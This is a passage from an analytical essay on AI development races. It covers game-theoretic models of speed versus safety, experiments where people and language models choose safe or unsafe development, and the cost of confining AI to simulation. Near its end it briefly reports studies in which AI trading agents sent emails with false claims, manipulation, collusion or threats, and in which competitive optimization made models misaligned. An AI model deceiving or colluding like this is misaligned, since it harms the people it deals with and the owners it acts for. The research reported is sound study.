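Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may still get there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this to the model for two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores after subtracting safety, the first state wins with probability

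exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness". A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if it is 6, and 99 percent if it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the state with the highest score always wins.

Luck generally makes the race safer, since a state has less reason to give up safety for a lead that may not help it. Luck also weakens the finding that information is dangerous. When states can see each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are evenly matched and cut corners, or that they are far apart and don't need to compete so hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is larger unless the race is very decisive. In the case they plotted, with enmity of 0.9, public information became safer than private information once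 *m* fell below 6. Complete ignorance was still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

It is therefore unclear whether AI developers should publish how capable their confined systems are. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a new technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. Developers who expect more computing power to improve their models predictably are probably nearer the high end, where openness between close rivals is dangerous.

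In another version of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the total risk. Both states take less care in this version, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In the original, only the winner can cause a disaster. The new version describes containment better, because a system that escaped from the losing developer could also do harm.

A large lead doesn't necessarily make a race safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a leader and a laggard deciding when to use a risky technology. If the rivals are moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper, a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

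### Whether shared danger restrains anyone

In the basic model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival, but people who fear human extinction would consider it much worse. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, to exceed the value of the prize, which they set at 1. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

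A simplified version shows how the size of *C* matters. In it, the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and a state racing alone always wins.

- If the rival pauses, pausing too is worth 0.5, an even chance of the prize. Racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better if *C* is more than about 2.3.
- If the rival races, pausing is worth −0.15*C*, because the state loses the prize and still shares the danger. Racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is better by 0.425, however large *C* is.

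So the danger deters only a state that expects its rival to pause. This is the second of the two games described at the start, where the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. In the full model neither state can be sure who will win, so a very high *C* can make a state pause even if its rival races, because the state that pauses may still win. Roussel and colleagues also describe cases in which both states race whatever happens, mostly when they are nearly level, and cases in which a confident leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it.

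They conclude that a mutual pause can be in each state's own interest. They think the room for a pause is small today but growing, and they cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that people are taking the danger more seriously. But letters and polls are weak evidence of how governments would act if they thought a rival was about to win.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion from a model in which two rivals are already racing to deploy human-level AI. The AI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability π and otherwise causes losses of *D* to both sides. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

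leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The term with *D* is the same in both, so it cancels, and the player deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/π. But counting the danger, the leader comes out ahead only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

For example, let *I* be 10, *D* be 100 and π be 0.8. A player will deploy once the AI is worth 12.5, though deployment has a negative expected value until the AI is worth 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper end rises to 262.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5. A bigger potential disaster therefore does not deter players and only widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss.

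The incentive to deploy first is stronger if developers think they are more careful than their rivals. A developer who thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent gains an extra 0.1 × *D* by going first. In the example this is 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy an AI of any positive value. By this reasoning, a developer's confidence in its own containment methods could lead it to release early.

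*D* cancels because Tan compares only leading with following, and in both cases someone deploys an AI that is equally likely to cause ruin. If a developer's patience would make its rival more patient, the developer has a third option, and *D* does not cancel when that option is included. Tan acknowledges that his model begins with the race already underway and assumes by default that the rival will accelerate. His result therefore describes the last stage of a race that nobody has managed to slow, and doesn't show that developers would ignore the danger earlier.

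### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing AI development in September 2026. Each firm develops at a speed between 0 and 1, and safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, but only while the more capable firm is above the level that safety knowledge can handle. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises.

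If the danger above the safe level is a constant λ per unit of time, three outcomes are possible.

| Danger | Equilibria |
|--|--|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they race together instead of keeping to the safe speed. If the danger is below this limit, both firms prefer to race even though they could agree not to, and those who would want them to stop are outsiders who bear the risk without sharing the profits. The upper limit is the extra growth that one firm gets from its own progress. If the danger is above this limit, a firm that is ahead will slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two limits, each firm wants to keep to the safe speed if the other will, and the threat of a renewed race can keep both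 of them to it.

In this model, competition does not always defeat restraint, but pacing works only if the firms start close enough to the safe level. If capability is already far ahead, waiting for safety to catch up costs too much and the firms keep racing. The firms must also judge the danger correctly, since one that thinks λ is low will race. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of disaster, so executives who also cared about other people, or about their own lives, would have more reason to pace.

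Pacing is harder when firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model stays secret for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. A cheating firm can race unnoticed for that long and build up a lead that its rival never closes. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = ½, a discount rate of 3 and a danger of 0.9, which lies between the limits of 0.5 and 1, pacing forever is worth 0.40 times the firm's starting profit. A race is worth 0.34 times that profit if the rival joins immediately and 0.42 times if the rival never notices. The firm will therefore cheat if it can stay hidden long enough, but not if the rival would join immediately.

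This raises a difficulty for containment. If a developer tests a system in a sealed simulation for a year, its rivals cannot see the system during that time or tell whether the developer is being careful or getting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms host outside evaluators, such as staff from METR, an organization that assesses AI models for danger. Rivals could then know about a confined system without anyone releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that a system causes no harm before deployment, which amounts to assuming that containment works.

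### How much rivalry adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of rivalry from other reasons for haste. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

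In Gan's main scenario, racing labs spend 50 percent, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff, they would spend 0.06 percent, finish in 69 months and run a 6 percent risk.

These outcomes differ for two reasons. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each lab considers only its own loss when it speeds up, even though a catastrophe would ruin all three. The second is the contest for a commercial prize, in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

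Gan measures the hazard externality and the contest by the smallest reduction in danger for which a lab will accept another month of delay. Under the common rule, where the labs decide together, that is 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, just enough to make up for getting the profits later. For a racing lab, the hazard externality adds 0.5 points and the contest adds 7.5, for a total of about 8.3, or 33 times as much.

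Each of the two causes makes the other worse, so the share of the extra catastrophe risk attributed to the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. It also depends on how dangerous developing AI at full speed is.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|--|--|--|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
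| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

These figures are less informative than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving them from the model. He also assumed that labs would spend 50 percent, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest's estimated strength therefore includes the effect of every motive that the model leaves out, such as a belief that the risk is low or a wish to cure diseases sooner.

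In Gan's own checks, no contest of any strength fits the assumed 50 percent share if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because labs would then want to go at least that fast even without a prize to compete for. Gan notes that AI researchers in surveys give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk from AI, although those estimates do not assume a rapid takeoff. Developers who share the median view might therefore hurry even without a commercial rival.

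Gan's result for a single careful lab bears most directly on the claim that restraint does not spread. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. One lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. This is well short of a solution, but it does reduce the risk, even in a model that favors racing. With a smaller prize, however, the rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

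Better safety methods alone don't solve the problem in this model either. If every lab raised the share of its computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would use the added protection to go faster, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With a common rule as well, the risk would be 4 percent. Cheap containment software might have a similar effect, making each system safer while encouraging developers to build more powerful ones sooner.

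In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, the industry spends more of it on speed and the risk rises. A firm can expect to gain from building human-level AI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita et al. suggest that mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit themselves could help in some circumstances.

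### The race as a story

The players in these models act on their beliefs about the prize and about each other. Some critics think these beliefs are mistaken and that talk of a race is helping to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the rhetoric of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was taking place. Roussel and colleagues note that Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), questioned whether winning would bring a decisive advantage.

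The same two philosophers and a colleague develop the criticism in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They think China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence so far, although they describe a narrative in the United States that the two countries are already racing. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI first. They warn that an American sprint could provoke China to start racing. They also cite analysts who think that spying would soon erase any lead, or that other countries could find countermeasures even against a superintelligence. If those analysts are right, the prize is much smaller than in the models.

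The history of missiles supports part of this. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the Americans hurried to build their own. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet lead they had been racing against did not exist, since they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

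But they did race, which is also the best reply to the critics. In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds to what it expects the others to do, so a false belief that a rival is racing has the same effect as a true one until somebody corrects it. A developer that rejects the story still has to deal with competitors who believe it. Some evidence also suggests that the belief is partly true. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered calls for a ban on superintelligence by pointing out that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment.

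*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Commercial rivalry doesn't depend on competition with China. The labs in Gan's model compete for customers, and they would do so even if no other country had AI.

The criticism is stronger against the claim that a race is inevitable. If false beliefs keep a race going, inspections, shared information or a credible public promise might end it, and that outcome could be stable if the game is one of trust. Politicians and executives who say that nobody can stop the race also give their rivals a reason not to try to stop it.

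### The missing number

All these models assume that a developer must give up capability or speed to be safer. Armstrong and colleagues define the score as capability minus safety, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues describe safety as a "tax on capability". In Tan's model the only way to make an AI safer is to wait, and in Fudenberg and Koh's the only way to avoid danger is to go slower. Because this tradeoff is an assumption of the models, their results are not evidence for the objection's first premise, that a developer gains capability by taking its system out of containment.

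A small change to the first model shows how much depends on it. Let the score be *c* − *ks*, where *k* is the capability that a team gives up for complete containment. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set *k* to 1. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the derivation works as before and gives

*s* = μ/(*ken*).

With five teams, maximum enmity and a μ of 1, the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If containment costs half as much, the risk falls to 60 percent. If it costs a fifth as much, all five teams choose complete containment and the risk is zero, even with the same number of teams and the same enmity. When teams know each other's capabilities, cutting the cost to a fifth lowers the risk only from 83 percent to 39 percent, because a team with a rival close behind still cuts corners to stay ahead.

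If simulation helped developers at some stage of the work, for example by letting an AI practice faster than it could in the physical world, *k* would be negative for that stage and competition would favor confinement. *k* probably also varies with the kind of containment, from close to zero for offline training on stored text to very large for permanent confinement.

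## Experiments in which people and language models race

The developers in these models consistently pursue their own payoffs. Experiments can test whether real players do the same. The results are relevant to the objection's third premise, that developers follow rewards even when these conflict with caution.

### Earlier contests

Economists have had volunteers compete in patent races, in which two players invest in research and the first to reach a target wins a prize. For *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), Kassab and Xie ran 470 such races with 94 people. In each round a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points, and the second point cost three times as much as the first. Players invested about 1.7 points a round when level, 1.5 when ahead and 0.9 when behind. In an older experiment, reported in *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), Zizzo found that leaders did not invest more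 than rivals who were fairly close behind. The results gave only limited support to the economic theory he tested.

Investing in these games costs money but isn't dangerous. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) came closer to the choice that AI developers face by letting two contestants choose between a safe strategy and a risky one. How much risk people took depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tended to pay off together. If they do, the leader can protect their position by gambling whenever the follower does.

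### A race with a dangerous shortcut

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed a game to resemble an AI race. They analyzed the choices of 338 of the people they recruited online. Each participant played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half.

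Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two won 50 each if they tied.

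At the end of the game, only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, someone who played Unsafe in half the rounds, in a group with a 60 percent maximum, ran a 30 percent risk.

The average earnings of players who never changed their strategy show what was at stake:

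| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, a player does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and both players are slightly better off if both race. At 60 and 90 percent, the game becomes one of trust, in which each player does best by matching the other.

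But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which makes trust fragile. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move gives a half-step lead, enough to win the whole prize. A developer that is careful whatever its rivals do can therefore lose to one that skips a single precaution. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one Unsafe move carries a 10 percent risk and raises average earnings from 59 to about 99.

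### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before they collected any data, and the results did not support them. They had expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but from the second round on, both groups played it 56 percent of the time. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict how they played. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

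They added the 10 percent group afterwards, and its members played Unsafe 64 percent of the time. One caption in the paper mistakenly reverses the direction of this difference. It is hard to know how much of the difference came from the lower risk, because the 10 percent group played months later than the others and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was not statistically significant in a regression that accounted for nationality and treated the choices within each pair as related.

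People responded to danger much less than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which strategies that earn more spread by imitation. When imitation is strong, nearly everyone plays Unsafe until the maximum risk reaches about 60 percent, and above that almost nobody does. The researchers had to make imitation much noisier to match the human data better. In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose Unsafe would have earned about a ninth as much as two who always chose Safe, yet Unsafe was still the more common choice. This fits the third premise only loosely, because many of these players seem to have pursued the lead at the expense of their earnings.

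The remaining findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the registered hypotheses had failed. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of switching to Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

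The type of analysis registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, gives a weaker result. The coefficient falls to 0.282, or about 1.3 times the odds, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). This method may remove some real copying from the estimate, since two players who imitate each other will tend to become a reckless pair or a careful one. The true effect could lie between the two estimates.

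The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the fullest regression, after both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). In simpler versions, which assume that position matters equally whatever the players have just done, leaders play Unsafe slightly more, though not significantly so. The effect is hard to measure partly because players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to play it anyway.

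The rules also gave trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to catching up. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher Unsafe payoff in every round without risk. In Kassab and Xie's patent races, by contrast, a player who expected to lose could save money by giving up, and followers invested the least. Whether trailing players take more risks seems to depend on the consequences of losing, and a real developer that is losing can still suffer from its own accidents.

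### From volunteers to AI companies

Every version of the game included a rival, so it can't show that competition caused the risk-taking. Unsafe paid more in every round, so people playing alone for the same payoffs might have chosen it just as often. The copying is better evidence of competitive pressure, but Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the regressions show only an association.

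The prize of 100 units was worth only £2, and participants were individuals who had two minutes to make each decision about a fictional company. A real company has investors pressing for growth, but it also has lawyers, a reputation and staff who may resign, and it can talk to its rivals or ask for regulation. It isn't obvious whether these differences would make a company more or less cautious than the participants were.

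A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The main purpose of containing an AI is to protect everyone else, so the experiment left out the strongest reason for caution. If their choices could have hurt strangers, some players might have been more careful, while others might have been less careful because they would have borne only part of the loss.

Players also did not choose between a simulated world and the real one. Like the mathematical models, the game assumed that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage, so it provides no evidence on whether containment makes an AI less capable. It does modestly support the weaker form of the objection, which requires only one developer to abandon caution. Small rewards were enough to make Unsafe the majority choice, but more than 40 percent of the choices were still Safe, which counts against assuming that nearly everyone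 abandons caution when a shortcut is rewarded.

### Language models in the same game

Developers increasingly use AI in their own work, and an AI system might one day advise a company on when to release a product, or make that decision for it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the human participants in the two-player game with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Five of the seven are small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google.

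| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|--|--|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 83% |

The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time whatever the maximum risk. Gemini 3 Flash played it 100 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 changed most sharply, playing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. At both levels of risk, this choice has the highest payoff if the two players act alike. But two copies of one model are likely to act alike, so the result is weak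 evidence of how Claude would play against a different model.

The models also played within a narrower range than people did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort 760 records of individual play, 340 of them human, by what happened in the first five rounds. The program found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its records fitted no common pattern. Its average was nearly the same as the human players', but the rival's previous move, which best predicted what people did next, was of little use for predicting its choices.

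A short description in the prompt changed the models' behavior far more than any personal trait changed people's. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing an executive with one of six levels of risk tolerance. Going from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured risk preference had almost no correlation with how often they played Unsafe.

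Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players using only the two OpenAI models. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more teams usually means more danger, but these small trials are a poor test of that because the round payoffs and prompt length changed along with the number of players.

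It is also unclear how well the models understood what they were doing. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also shifted when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story. The stronger models may do much better.

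### If AI systems help run the race

If these differences carried over to real decisions, they would matter to the third premise, which treats developers as people with mixed motives. Human executives vary, so a few might hold back when most would not, but companies that took advice from the same model could all wait or all race. A company could also change how much risk the model recommends by rewriting a sentence of its instructions. An executive worried about a rival could make the advice bolder this way, and the model would then offer no independent check on the pressure to compete.

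Training may push in the same direction. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reported that optimizing language models to win customers, voters or social media audiences can produce misaligned behavior as a side effect. The incentives resemble those in the objection from competition, because the company gains from a more persuasive model while the public bears most of the harm from deception.

Some models behave badly in a competitive market even when nobody has tried to provoke them. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents traded on behalf of different owners in a simulated market and negotiated by email. A classifier labeled 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, and such emails appeared in all 20 runs. They were associated with shortages in the market and with how the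 other agents behaved, but not with how successful a model was. Similarly, the people in the AI race played Unsafe more often after their rivals had done so.

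## What training in simulation costs, as measured

The models and games described so far assume that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage. Engineers have measured part of that disadvantage, because many of them train AI in simulation for reasons unrelated to containment. They usually do so because virtual worlds are cheaper to customize than the real one, and faster and safer to practice in. Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research, whose team adapted the video game Minecraft for AI research, gave these reasons in Castelvecchi's *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs* (2016).

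The drawback of training in simulation is the sim-to-real gap. Engineers can measure it by comparing how often a policy, the program that chooses a robot's actions, succeeds in simulation and on a physical robot. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tests for a robot arm, every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. When researchers ran the same episodes in both settings, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 succeeded only on the robot. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved too easily.

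A gap of this kind means that tests run only in simulation will be too optimistic. But a developer worried about competition needs to know whether a policy trained in simulation does worse in the real world than a rival's policy trained on real data, because a policy can lose twenty points on leaving the simulator and still beat the rival's.

### How engineers narrow the gap

A common method is to randomize the simulator. In 2016 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complained that a neural network could learn to find its way through a maze and then get completely lost if somebody changed the maze's color. A network that has practiced in mazes of many colors can't rely on any one of them. In symbols, the developer looks for the policy π with the highest average reward,

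average over ξ of *R*(π, ξ),

where ξ stands for the simulator's settings and *R* for how well the policy does under them. If the settings vary enough, the real world may be little different from one more variation. Deshpande, Guru and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoB0T*, varied the lights, surface materials, friction, joint damping and camera positions, and added random errors to the movements that the robot was learning to copy.

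Engineers can also copy a real place into simulation. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated a room from smartphone pictures, with an AI agent doing much of the modeling. Reproducing the scene and seven objects took a little over seven hours and cost about $23.

A learned world model replaces hand-written physics with a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. The robot can then practice on the predictions. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised a robot's average success on four tasks from 43.4 percent with imitation alone to 75.1 percent.

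As a last resort, developers can mix real data with simulated data or use it for a final round of training, though this doesn't always help. In *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025), adding 50 simulated demonstrations to 50 real ones improved every method tested. But Yang and colleagues found that adding 100 real demonstrations to 800 simulated ones per task lowered their policies' success rate from 67 to 53 percent. They suspected the images were the cause. In a smaller test, they kept the simulated movements but replaced the simulated images with real camera images, and successes rose from six in ten attempts to ten in ten.

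### Robots that never saw real robot data

Deshpande and colleagues trained robot policies using only simulated demonstrations, 1.7 million in total. Their best policy, MolmoBot, succeeded in 79.2 percent of real attempts to pick up objects and place them. A version of π0.5, a leading model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 39.2 percent, although it had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. These results are evidence against the belief, held by most roboticists until recently, that a policy needs at least some real data to work well outside the simulator.

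Much of MolmoBot's lead probably came from its newer design rather than its training data. When Deshpande and colleagues trained a model with an older design on the same simulated data, it succeeded only 46.5 percent of the time. They point out that the older design did much worse still when its developers had trained it on real data. These results show no sign that training in simulation put the robot at a disadvantage.

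Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using a humanoid robot that had to walk, squat, carry things and, in one task, close a cabinet door with its foot. They started from the same pretrained model each time and changed only the demonstrations.

| Training data for each task | Success on the real robot |
|--|--|
| 100 real demonstrations | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated demonstrations | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated demonstrations | 66.7% |

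With equal amounts of data, policies trained in simulation and policies trained on real data differed by two successes in sixty attempts, too few to be meaningful. Simulation's advantage came from supplying more data. Collecting 50 successful demonstrations took 1.8 times as long on the real robot, averaged over the three tasks. Yang and colleagues also tested the policies after moving the furniture, the objects and the robot's starting point. Policies trained in simulation succeeded 69 percent of the time and policies trained on real data 23 percent. But only the simulated demonstrations had covered the new positions, so this gap reflects the effort needed to collect varied data.

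*SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results so far, though the same caution applies. Its AI agents used internet pictures of mugs, pots and chargers to write programs that generate endless plausible variants, then adapted a single human demonstration to each variant. The resulting policies beat policies trained on 60 real demonstrations per task by 30 percent on average. With 160 sets of simulated objects and more than 300 hours of generated practice across the three tasks, they scored above 96 percent on every task. Sixty demonstrations is not many, and a developer with a large fleet of robots could collect far more. But few developers have such a fleet, and the rest have a good commercial reason to use simulation.

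Poor simulated data can still be nearly useless. Dai and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write programs for the same tasks. The programs succeeded more than 95 percent of the time in simulation, but policies trained on their movements failed almost completely on the real robot. The movements had odd pauses and uneven speeds, and the robot often reached for objects that its wrist camera couldn't see. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five policies trained only in simulation averaged 25 percent on a real arm and hung a mug on a rack once in ten attempts. Seven months later, Dai and colleagues exceeded 96 percent on tasks that included hanging a mug. The robots and scoring differed, so the two figures don't measure progress, but they show how much results depend on the quality of the simulation.

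Simulators handle soft materials and delicate contact badly, so Deshpande and colleagues limited themselves to rigid objects and things with hinges or sliders. Their robot opened real doors in two of nine attempts, though faulty hardware was partly responsible. They expect reliable products to need some data from the places where the robots will work. A survey of robot models, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), reports that reinforcement learning on robots already at work folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes more than doubled the amount of work done on the hardest task and roughly halved the failures.

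### Simulated miles and road miles

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expected to pass 7 billion simulated miles by the end of October 2018 and was adding 10 million a day (Waymo, 2018). Its cars had driven 270 million miles on real roads without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). At the 2018 rate, the simulator would cover that distance in 27 days.

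Simulated and real miles serve different purposes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner loop in which the driving software practices in a simulator and a program called the Critic rewards or penalizes its actions. In an outer loop, the Critic searches records of real driverless trips for bad driving. Waymo generates better responses to those situations, trains the software on them, and tests the result in the simulator before putting it on the road.

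The inner loop works only if simulated traffic responds to the car. When Waymo replayed recordings, the surrounding vehicles did not react to the car. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company therefore uses closed-loop simulation, where a driver who gets cut off can brake or swerve. This lets the software practice for events too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a vehicle suddenly crossing three lanes of a freeway.

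Waymo nevertheless insists that "no amount of simulation" reproduces the range of situations and reactions its cars meet when they are fully in charge, and that driving with a human at the wheel doesn't either. If this is right, the cautious intermediate step of having the AI act under close supervision also gives the developer less information. Waymo has a commercial reason to think so, since few rivals have comparable road data, and it gives no figures for how a car trained only in simulation would drive. Driverless experience has not solved every problem either. Sataua reports that Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in November 2026, after the company had restricted its service and made corrections for the same problem in May.

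### Code is easy to simulate, but users are not

Simulating a software agent's working environment requires no physics, and a developer can copy that environment almost perfectly. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding agent, Composer, mainly on artificial tasks in simulated environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor write that this approach has worked very well, and that coding suits reinforcement learning partly because it is much easier to simulate than robotics.

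In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says the training environments must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, because the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake. A model that detects this may learn habits that suit only the fake environment.

What Cursor can't copy well is the person giving the instructions. It therefore also trains Composer on its users. Cursor releases a version of the model, watches how people respond, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model and checks it against a set of standard tests. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. In a controlled comparison among users, Jackson and colleagues measured these changes:

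| Measure | Change after training on live use |
|--|--|
| The agent's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

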